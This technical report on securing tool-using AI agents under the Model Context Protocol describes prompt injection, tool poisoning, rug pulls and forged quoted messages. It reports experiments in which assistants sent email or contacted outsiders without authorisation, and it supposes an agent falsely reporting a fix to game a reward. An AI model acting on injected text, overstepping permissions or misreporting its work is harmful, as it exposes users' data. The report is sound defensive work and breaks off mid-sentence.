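# Security defences for tool-using AI agents: tool descriptions, call logs and reasoning before execution

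## How an AI agent calls tools and where attackers get in

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions outside the model that do things like read a file or send an email. The model produces only text. An ordinary program finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and adds the results to the model's input. Coding assistants edit files this way, and office assistants search mailboxes.

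Instructions and data both reach the model as text in the same context, which is everything it reads before producing its next output. An email or web page can therefore contain sentences that the model follows as if its user had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It leads to a bad answer if the model can only chat, but a model that can send email may send a private document to the attacker.

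Developers have three broad ways to make tool calls safer without removing the tools. They can say more about what each tool does, record every call, or have a model reason about a call before it runs. How effective each one is depends on how a tool call works.

### The agent loop

Take an office assistant with three tools: `search_email`, `read_file` and `send_message`. A support worker asks it to summarise ticket 4812, which a customer opened by email with a log file attached. The assistant then works in a loop:

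1. The application that the worker is using, called the host, loads the definitions of the three tools and puts them in the model's context, along with its standing instructions and the worker's request.
2. The model reads all of this and outputs a proposed call: the tool name `search_email` and the argument "ticket 4812".
3. The host reads the proposal, applies whatever checks it has, and runs the tool.
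4. The host adds the result, here the customer's email, to the context and queries the model again.
5. The model proposes `read_file` on the attached log. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a summary for the worker instead of another call.

The work in steps 2 and 3 is strictly divided. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models only emit a structured request and never receive the code that carries it out. The model's only information about `send_message` is the description someone wrote for it and the results of earlier calls.

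Text also stays in the agent's context across tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message and which includes earlier messages and calls in each new prompt. A hostile sentence that arrives with the third call is still there at the fortieth, unless the agent has condensed the conversation to save space.

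The definition of `send_message` is in the agent's context at every step, even when the agent is only summarising a ticket and does not need to send anything. This gives attackers a reason to target the ticket.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The three tools may well come from three different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets one application use them all. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) illustrates its appeal with three applications and three tools, which need nine custom connectors without a common protocol but only six connections with one. The project's July 2026 release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

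MCP has three roles. The host is the application that contains the model or communicates with it. A server is a separate program that offers tools. A client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces security policy. The company that provides `search_email` can log a search for "ticket 4812" but cannot see what the assistant did with the answer.

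This isolation keeps the servers from reading one another, but the model still reads text from all of them in the same context.

When a client asks a server what it offers, the server replies with a list of tool definitions. A definition of `send_message` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Send a message to a colleague or customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
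    "properties": {
      "recipient": { "type": "string", "description": "Email address" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The description is free text that the model reads when it chooses a tool. The input schema lists the arguments and their types, and also contains free text. Annotations are machine-readable labels, and the one here marks a tool that changes something rather than only reading. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a display title, icons and an output schema. It tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which is sensible, since the server writes them.

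To call a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name, the arguments and some protocol metadata. The standard request does not include why the model chose a particular recipient or which email the address came from.

### Where attackers get in

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where a server's text enters the model's context unchecked. The model reads tool descriptions while it plans, text inside input schemas while it fills in arguments, and tool results while it decides what to do next. The paper assumes an attacker who runs a malicious server that the user has installed alongside legitimate ones, but who cannot touch the user's messages, the host's standing instructions, the framework's code or the model. This attacker only has to publish a package that somebody installs, and the customer who writes ticket 4812 needs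 even less access.

The customer attacks through *injection through tool results*. The ticket describes a real fault, then adds a line telling the assistant to find the latest password-reset email and send it to an outside address. The `search_email` tool works exactly as described and returns what the customer wrote.

*Tool poisoning* puts the same kind of instruction in a tool definition. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack and demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. In the adding tool's description, they falsely wrote that all emails had to go to a certain address "to prevent proxying issues". Cursor's agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, although the user had named a different recipient.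 The agent did not have to call the adding tool. A poisoned calendar add-on could redirect the office assistant's `send_message` in the same way, and a list of the tools called would show only trusted ones.

A *rug pull* is a harmful change to a tool that the user has already approved. The server's owner can rewrite the tool's description, or change its implementation and leave the metadata alone. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack as a change to the implementation with the metadata left alone. MCP lets tool lists change over time and recommends, but does not require, that servers notify subscribed clients of changes.

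In a *name collision*, two servers offer tools with the same or nearly the same name, and the assistant calls the attacker's `send_message` instead of the intended one. The Model Context Protocol specification calls for unique tool names only within a single server. It recommends that hosts add a prefix, and warns that the names servers give themselves can also clash. Codex uses prefixes, and Bolin shows a weather tool that appears to the model as `mcp__weather__get-forecast`.

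*Manipulated arguments* make the assistant call the right tool on the wrong target. For example, it calls `send_message` with an address one letter off, or `read_file` on the payroll instead of the log. They are usually the effect of an injection or a poisoned description rather than a separate way in, but they deserve their own name because a check on tool names alone will miss them. People miss them as well. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approval dialogs in two popular hosts, Claude Desktop and Cline, display every argument, but that users have to scroll sideways to read the long ones.

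An attacker can also supply a *tool whose code does more than its definition describes*. Suppose `send_message` delivers each message and secretly copies it to the developer. The definition contains nothing hostile, the worker wanted the call, and the arguments are correct. The model can't detect the copying by reading carefully, because it isn't shown the code. The host may not contain the damage either. The Codex sandbox restricts file and network access only for the agent's own shell tool, and MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

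The remaining two classes need no outside attacker. In a *harmful request from the user*, the worker asks the assistant to gather a colleague's private mail and send it to a competitor. Every call the assistant makes matches what the user wants. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) counts such insiders among the adversaries of MCP systems, particularly where tools have wider access than the job requires.

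An *agent pursuing an aim of its own* acts on a goal that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. For example, if training rewarded the assistant for closing tickets, it might message the customer that the fault is fixed when it is not. This differs from a mistake, such as misreading the ticket number, though a single call may look the same in both cases.

Published catalogues divide the field more finely. Shaikh and Montaruli list 25 classes, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues list 49 attacks. Some of the 49, such as intercepting network traffic, are familiar from ordinary software.

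### When each defence acts

More detailed tool descriptions take effect first, before the model chooses a tool. The description of `send_message` could state that messages may leave the company, and an annotation could prompt the host to ask for approval. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full text that the model sees. It also recommended pinning, in which the client stores a checksum of the approved definition so that it can detect any later change. Pinning catches a rewritten description but not new code on a remote server behind an old description. A more basic problem is that the person who writes the definition may be the attacker.

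Reasoning comes next, between the proposal in step 2 and the execution in step 3. The agent's own model can write out why the call serves the user's request, or a separate model, called a guard model, can judge the call. Both can check the call's actual arguments, which tool definitions don't contain, but either can be wrong, especially if it reads the same hostile text that misled the agent. Enforcement, a check in ordinary code that blocks an action whatever the model decides, can happen at the same point. For example, a rule that `send_message` can only send to company addresses would stop the password-reset theft even if no model detected the attack, but it would also stop the worker from answering the customer.

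Rostamzadeh and colleagues classified thirteen defence products and prototypes, and only two of them act on how the model chooses a tool and its arguments. Most of the others scan tool definitions beforehand, monitor behaviour at run time, or put a gateway between the agent and its tools.

As the agent runs, the host writes a trace, the ordered record of calls, arguments and results, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. A monitor can read the trace during execution and stop the session, or an investigator can read it afterwards, though a log cannot undo a message that has already been sent. A better trace also records provenance, which links a value to the earlier input it came from, so the investigator can see that the outside address came from the ticket. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that clients log tool usage for audit.

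The attack classes differ in where evidence of them first appears, and hence in which defence has anything to work with:

| Attack | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|
| Injection through tool results | The returned text, before the next call |
| Tool poisoning | The tool definition, before any call |
| Rug pull | A difference from the approved definition; if only the code changed, the tool's behaviour |
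| Name collision | The combined list of tools |
| Manipulated arguments | The proposed call, compared with the user's request |
| Code that does more than it says | The server's code or its network traffic |
| Harmful request from the user | The user's message |
| Agent's own aim | Possibly its written reasoning, or a pattern across many calls |

### How to score a defence

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) gives it as a formula:

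$$ASR = \frac{1}{|S_a|} \sum_{s \in S_a} \mathbb{1}\left[G_s(C(s))\right] \times 100\%$$

Here S_a is the set of attack scenarios, C(s) is the list of calls the agent executed in scenario s, and G_s tests whether those calls did what the attacker wanted. The bracket is 1 if they did and 0 if not. The test checks arguments as well as tool names, so a call to `send_message` with the attacker's address counts as a success for the attacker, but the tool name alone is not enough.

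Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. In 64.9% of the cases Shaikh and Montaruli counted as vulnerable, the strongest evidence was a dispatched tool call. In 12.1%, their own collecting server received the planted secret. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests a monitor called Argus, counts an attack as successful if the harm occurs first, even if Argus then detects it. By that rule, a log read only after the harm does not count as a successful defence, however useful it is to an investigator. The paper also counts a run as defended if the agent itself declined the injected instruction, so measuring Argus's contribution requires the rate for the same agent without Argus.

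The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a defence wrongly flags, and it depends on what counts as a case. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using agents. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The share of tasks is higher because one flagged output is enough to stop a task. If a detector flags each output independently with probability p, a task with n outputs gets at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 30.1%, that is about 66% for three outputs and 76% for four. The same detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so a low rate on one kind of text may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

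If an assistant makes 10,000 harmless calls a day, even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate per call will raise 100 false alarms a day, which somebody has to read or learn to ignore.

Task success, which many papers call utility, is the share of runs in which the agent completes what the user asked for. Without this measure, a defence that blocks every call would look perfect. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* therefore scores task success separately from security, including in attack scenarios. This distinguishes a defence that stops the attack but still lets the worker get a summary from one that prevents the assistant from working.

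High task success is no evidence of safety, though. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines ICoA, an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task after it completes the injected one. On one model, Llama 3.3 70B, ICoA succeeded about as often as an older attack, but the agent's success rate on users' tasks was 11.4 percentage points higher. In the running example, the agent would send the email to the attacker and still give the worker a good summary of ticket 4812.

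### What different studies can measure

Design analysis examines specifications and source code. It can show that an attack is possible, or that a given check could never detect it, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed. For example, the coverage figures of Rostamzadeh and colleagues record whether a defence is in a position to stop an attack, and the researchers state that they did not measure how often it would. Surveys of published tools can count problems such as missing or wrong labels, but a wrong label is not yet an attack, and a survey does not show how a model would respond to it.

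The attack success rates, false-positive rates and task success rates in this report come from controlled experiments. These are the only studies here that can attribute a change to a defence, because they run the same agent with and without it. Their results hold for the models and attacks tested. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

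Reports from deployed systems describe what happened to real users under real workloads. They rarely give an attack rate, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. In studies of intent, researchers judge what the user, an attacker or the agent itself was trying to achieve. They can score these judgements when they set the aim themselves, but the true aim behind a real trace is usually unknown. An employee who forwards a customer's file for a good reason may produce the same tool calls as one who is stealing it.

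## What follows from the design of annotations and permissions

Annotations are the part of a tool definition that ordinary code can act on. A host cannot easily judge the risk in "Send a message to a colleague or customer", but it can check whether `readOnlyHint` is true. MCP has had four such true-or-false labels since March 2025. Model Context Protocol's post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) gives their defaults and an example of what a client might do with each:

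| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if omitted | Client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes things, can it do more than add to them? | true | If true, warn before running |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | false | If true, retry after a failure |
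| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

Each annotation defaults to its least safe value, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

Even when applied accurately to the office assistant's tools, the four labels are better suited to accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder, than to data theft. `send_message` is not read-only, but it isn't destructive either, because it adds a message and deletes nothing. A client that warns only about destructive tools would run it without a warning, even though leaking a document can't be undone. `search_email` is read-only and open-world, since strangers write emails. It therefore has the same `openWorldHint: true` as `send_message`, although the label marks a way for hostile text to come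 in on `search_email` and a way for private data to go out on `send_message`. None of the four labels marks a tool that reads private data.

### Hints from servers that may lie

Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP who reviewed the original proposal, raised a more basic problem when he asked how such a label would help a client that could not trust it. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title.

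The cautious defaults make their objection stronger. If a client already assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool, a label can only make it more lenient, which helps a malicious server. `destructiveHint: true` repeats what the client already assumes, but `readOnlyHint: true` changes that assumption, and a server that deletes files can set it as easily as one that only reads them.

The maintainers respond that many servers are trusted. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can use their hints to decide which calls need confirmation. It can also feed the hints into a policy engine, a program that combines several signals to enforce rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The specification's rule about untrusted servers was a compromise that treats every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. The documentation for the C#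 software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and advises that clients should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

Each side is right about a different kind of server. But the maintainers' answer depends on clients telling the two kinds apart, and the Model Context Protocol post acknowledges that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Those clients would trust the poisoned adding tool from Invariant Labs, because the user had installed it.

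The post also separates hints, which inform a decision and stay useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which have to be true and so must be enforced by something other than the label. A practical test is to ask what happens if the label is false. If `idempotentHint` is wrong, a customer may get the same message twice. If the host relies on a label to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a false label means a leak, so network controls or a sandbox should provide that guarantee instead.

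The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends but does not require that a person always be in the loop to give approval, and it leaves the design of the interface to the host.

### The lethal trifecta as a rule

Even an honest label describes only one tool, and data theft usually takes several. `search_email` is fairly harmless in an assistant that can only display text, but riskier in one that also has `send_message`. The developer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Researchers have demonstrated this combination with a hostile calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a local tool for running code. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the session as a whole rather than on any single tool or server.

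A commenter on Willison's newsletter proposed turning this into a rule for the host. Give each tool f three labels: p(f) if it reads private data, u(f) if it returns untrusted content, and x(f) if it can send data out. The host keeps two flags for the session, P and U, which both start as false. Before each call it checks

$$\text{block } f \quad \text{if} \quad x(f) \land P \land U$$

and after each call it updates

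$$P \leftarrow P \lor p(f), \qquad U \leftarrow U \lor u(f).$$

On ticket 4812, where the customer has asked for a password-reset email, the rule works like this:

| Proposed call | Labels | P and U before the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_email`, "ticket 4812" | p, u | Both false | Runs; both become true |
| `read_file`, the attached log | p, u | Both true | Runs, because it cannot send data out |
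| `send_message`, to the attacker | x | Both true | Blocked |

The rule stops the theft without anybody recognising the hostile sentence, but it would also stop the worker from telling the customer that the ticket had arrived. A mailbox contains both private data and strangers' text, so a single search disables `send_message` for the rest of the session. The commenter's version lets a human approve the call instead, but a support worker would then have to approve every reply.

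One false label can make the rule ineffective. Suppose the company behind `search_email` regards the mailbox as a closed system and omits the label u. This could be an honest mistake, since the post notes that "external" can mean outside the company network or just outside the local machine. U then stays false after the search, and an injected instruction in the email can go straight to `send_message`. Reading the log would have set U, but the attacker has no reason to wait for that. Leaving x off `send_message` is worse, because the rule can then never block that tool.

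If all the labels are missing, the host can treat them as false, but then the rule never blocks anything. If it assumes the worst instead, the first call sets both flags and the host blocks every later call, even one to a calculator. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how often published tools carry labels, and the next section covers surveys of this.

Correct labels leave two further gaps. First, tool definitions enter the context before any call, so a host that has loaded definitions from an untrusted server should start with U already true. Second, some harm doesn't need all three ingredients. For example, an injected instruction to delete the support archive needs only untrusted content and a deletion tool.

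The host also has to do the tracking, because only it keeps the full history. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the July specification lists the removal of protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent of the others.

### The proposed labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) for new annotations or related features. SEP-1913, from GitHub and OpenAI, covered trust and sensitivity. SEP-1984 proposed a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three each proposed a single label: `unsafeOutputHint` (SEP-1561), `secretHint` (SEP-1560) and `trustedHint` (SEP-1487).

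SEP-1913 comes closest to what the trifecta rule needs. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025), it covers labels on results as well as tools, including `privateHint`, `sensitiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. It also covers labels for individual items in a mixed result and rules for carrying sensitivity markers through a session. Search results could then label the customer's email as untrusted and a colleague's email as internal, so that only the customer's email would set U.

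This would help most when a trustworthy server returns hostile text written by someone else, but it wouldn't help against a malicious server that misreports its own output.

The July 2026 specification includes none of the five proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up an interest group whose initial agenda included SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts but not the other three. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. It is also considering whether annotations should be able to change between calls. This would matter for a tool like `read_file`, whose risk depends on which file it reads.

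In late November, the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals still contained none of the five. The next release is due on 30 March 2027. According to the protocol's roadmap, older proposals remain valid but need a sponsor and a place in the review queue before their next formal review, and the review window closes two and a half months before the release. The *SEP Guidelines* require the sponsor to be a working group or, in exceptional cases, the core maintainers. An interest group cannot sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group that does.

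For now, a company that controls both its hosts and its servers can put its own labels in `_meta`, a field for custom metadata, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore them.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 track individual pieces of data instead of setting two flags for the whole session. Neither uses a model to judge whether a call looks suspicious.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies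 the call.

For ticket 4812, the plan would be to search for the ticket, read the log, have the quarantined model summarise both, and show the worker the result. The injected instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call `send_message` or change the plan. However, the instruction can still corrupt a value. If the worker asks the assistant to reply to the address given in the ticket, the attacker can choose that address, and splitting the models doesn't prevent this. The tags are meant for this case, since they let a policy reject a recipient that came from an untrusted email.

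CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security assistant that must get approval before it isolates a computer from the network. If its plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the plan reaches the isolation call, after all the earlier steps have run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite-state model and checks it against rules about the order of events before any tool runs. It treats loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

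*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a different concern, that Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make static analysis difficult and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. CaMeLoT avoids part of this difficulty because CaMeL's interpreter already excludes arbitrary `while` loops and similar constructs. Requirements that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the plan runs.

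*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop but labels each value. An integrity label marks the value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from two values is untrusted if either of them was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if a worker and a customer may read a ticket, and the worker and an engineer may read an internal file, only the worker may read a summary of the two.

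FIDES then applies two policies before a call:

- An action with consequences may run only if its label is trusted.
- Data may go to a set of recipients R only if all of them are among its permitted readers S, that is, if $R \subseteq S$.

The first policy would severely limit a simple agent, because reading one email makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting the untrusted text in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to `send_message` as the message body without reading it. Developers can then require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted body. If the planner needs information about the text, it can query a quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may control that answer, but can hardly fit an instruction into one bit.

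Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning secret values do not flow directly into places an attacker can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what an attacker could infer from the order or timing of the agent's calls. Preventing such inferences would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions after any private read.

They also tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21. With the checks on, there were no successful injections against FIDES or the ordinary agent. So the policies provide the security, and hiding text in variables mainly recovers some of the usefulness that the policies take away. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded them on manual review,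 which set aside blocked calls, messages the policy permitted and attacks that only altered text.)

The cost was considerable, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
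| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Most of this gap existed even without policy checks, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. That part should shrink with better models, and the reasoning model o1 already raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. The rest is harder to remove because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity policy forbids.

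The zero is less impressive because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This fairly tests whether the mechanism works when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own mailbox doesn't have a list of future attacks. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trusted, so its guarantee does not cover tool poisoning.

These designs also don't deal with a user who means harm. Costa and colleagues note that if developers use only the integrity policy, any release of confidential data happens in a trusted context and "can be assumed to be intentional", but an insider may intend to leak the data. The confidentiality policy would stop the worker from sending a colleague's mail to a competitor if the competitor is not among the mail's permitted readers. Neither policy would stop an assistant from telling the customer a fault is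 fixed when it isn't, if the planner chose that message without any help from an attacker.

### Must agents always fall for prompt injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no such design can be both safe and fully useful. They object to the idea that an agent can separate instructions from data. For example, an email asking for a travel refund might state that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, but the approval may be false. A defence that ignores everything in the email will also ignore real approvals.

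Their theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has faked the evidence. Because the agent observes the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability π in both, so

$$\underbrace{\pi}_{\text{carries out the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-\pi)}_{\text{blocks the legitimate action}} = 1.$$

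At least one of the two error rates is therefore one half or more.

The proof is correct and very short, but the theorem's relevance to a deployment depends almost entirely on whether such a pair of situations exists there. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not establish this for every deployment. If the assistant can ask the department head through a channel the attacker doesn't control, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem does not apply.

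The title also claims more than the theorem proves. An agent with π = 0 never falls for the attack, but it refuses every legitimate request that looks the same as the attack. FIDES makes roughly this trade-off in its banking tasks.

Whether that bargain is worth it depends on numbers the theorem leaves out. Let q be the probability that a request like this is an attack, L the loss if the agent carries out an attack, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate request. The expected cost is

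$$q\,\pi L + (1-q)(1-\pi)B.$$

This is linear in π, so the agent should always act if qL is less than (1 − q)B and always block if qL is greater. If leaking a password-reset email is a thousand times as bad as refusing to forward one, the agent should forward it only when the chance of an attack is below about 0.1%. For confirming a meeting, the comparison could easily favour acting.

The paper's experiments show that models judge these cases badly on their own. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked for read-only help such as a summary. The attacking model had three attempts per scenario, with up to 15 rounds of revision in each. The assistant sent an email in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The assistant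 had correctly identified the plain version as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own instruction. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, without changes.

This is strong evidence against leaving the decision to the model, but weaker evidence against enforcement, which the experiment did not include. The assistant's standing instructions also told it to send email directly when appropriate, without asking the user. FIDES would have labelled the whole email untrusted, including the forged quotation, and its integrity policy would have blocked the call however convincing the forgery was.

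Another of their experiments suggests that agents overstep less when the user simply states which actions need approval. A colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to write to an outside contact, that the user had not. Out of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Many of the errors therefore came from permissions that nobody had spelled out, but spelling them out is no substitute for a check in code, because no attacker in the experiment was trying to get around the user's instruction.

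### Which layer can stop which attack

MCP-DPT, a taxonomy from Rostamzadeh and colleagues, is useful for deciding who should do the enforcing. It divides an MCP system into six layers: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network transport, and the registry that distributes servers. It assigns each attack a primary layer, the earliest one with enough authority and visibility to prevent the attack, and a secondary layer that can contain the damage.

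A rug pull, in which a tool turns malicious only after approval, shows why both the registry and the host need to check tools. The registry can inspect a tool's metadata at submission, but a tool like this will pass. Only the host can monitor what it does later.

Existing products cover these layers unevenly. Of the thirteen defences in the study, eleven can act on tool poisoning, eight on prompt injection, only one on the interception of network traffic, and none on control-flow hijacking at the host.

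MCP-DPT assigns prompt injection primarily to the model provider, which is debatable. The model is the first component that could refuse a hostile instruction, but the forged quotations worked because it could not check who wrote them. The host can trace the text to `search_email` and block the call to `send_message`. By the taxonomy's own criteria of authority and visibility, the host seems the better primary layer for any attack that ends in a tool call, with the model's resistance as a useful extra.

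The host cannot detect when a `send_message` tool secretly copies each message to the tool's developer. Only the server's sandbox or network controls, or a registry that examines code as well as metadata, can stop the copying.

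## Surveys of published tools and their labels

A host can apply the trifecta rule only if its tools have labels. The share of tools without annotations was 58.8% in one 2026 survey and 26.0% in another, and a single publisher accounts for most of the difference.

### How many tools have annotations

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) took 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry, a public directory. All were packages from npm, the main JavaScript package site, and ran on the user's own computer. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were unavailable.

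In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers in the registry that had a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool.

| Set of tools | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar, random draw of local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Afsar, earlier hand-picked set of well-known servers | 200 | 41.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, all remote servers that answered | 98,291 | 26.0% |
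| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |

The largest publisher, registered as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, supplied 45.0% of the tools in the census and set all four annotation fields on every one of them. Without it, the share of tools with all four fields falls from 61.7% to 30.3%. Randomly sampling servers reduces this skew but doesn't eliminate it, since one of Afsar's servers offered 300 tools. The remaining gap of about 12 percentage points may reflect the difference between local and remote servers. As a rough estimate, half of published tools have no annotations. The figure is lower in Afsar's hand-picked set because well-known servers are more likely to have annotations.

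Developers seem to decide on annotations for a whole server rather than for each tool. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. If the office assistant's owner had picked three of those 194 servers at random, the chance that all three had annotations would be about (72/194)³, or 5%. People don't pick servers at random, but a host that uses several servers will probably have some tools without annotations.

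A filled field may not give the host much information either, because a value supplied by a template is weaker evidence than one somebody chose after looking at the tool. The most common combination in the census (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) covered 39.9% of tools. Excluding the largest publisher, which applies that combination as a template, lowers the share to 7.3%. The template may well be correct for most of that publisher's tools, but Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of them to check, and they draw no conclusions about the publisher's intent.

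Developers may also fill in the fields because a form requires it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), quotes an error message from the company's submission form saying that every tool must set three of the hints "to true or false". The developer's example tool sets all three to false, which meets the stated requirement whether or not anybody thought about the answers.

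Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but mostly on tools they also marked read-only, where the hint has no meaning even if its value is correct. Servers declared a destructive operation for only 3.1% of tools, and excluding the largest publisher hardly changes this figure.

For the trifecta rule, this means that a host which assumes the worst about unlabelled tools would do so for about half of them.

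### What descriptions leave out

Afsar found no fatal errors in the input schemas of all 2,766 tools. The free text in the tool definitions is much less reliable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared tool descriptions with code across 10,831 servers and sorted the problems into 18 kinds. The most common was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. Generic names such as `read_file` are harmless on one server, but they are likely to collide when an agent uses several, even without an attacker. They also counted 3,449 cases of descriptions giving a parameter the wrong meaning, 931 of undeclared behaviour and 773 of descriptions omitting side effects. These counts are rough because the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to find and group the problems.

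Tool and parameter descriptions rarely include explicit security advice. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found such advice in 7.00% of tool descriptions and 1.83% of parameter descriptions.

When other tools have careless descriptions, an honest developer or an attacker can also attract more calls by writing a careful one. When Wang and colleagues offered GPT-4o mini several servers that did the same job, it chose the one with the well-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

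### When the description and the code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied the accuracy of descriptions more closely. They treat a tool T as a pair (D, C). D is everything the model can see, including the name, description and input schema, and C is the code. Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each as claimed in D or as actually carried out by C. A tool is inconsistent if

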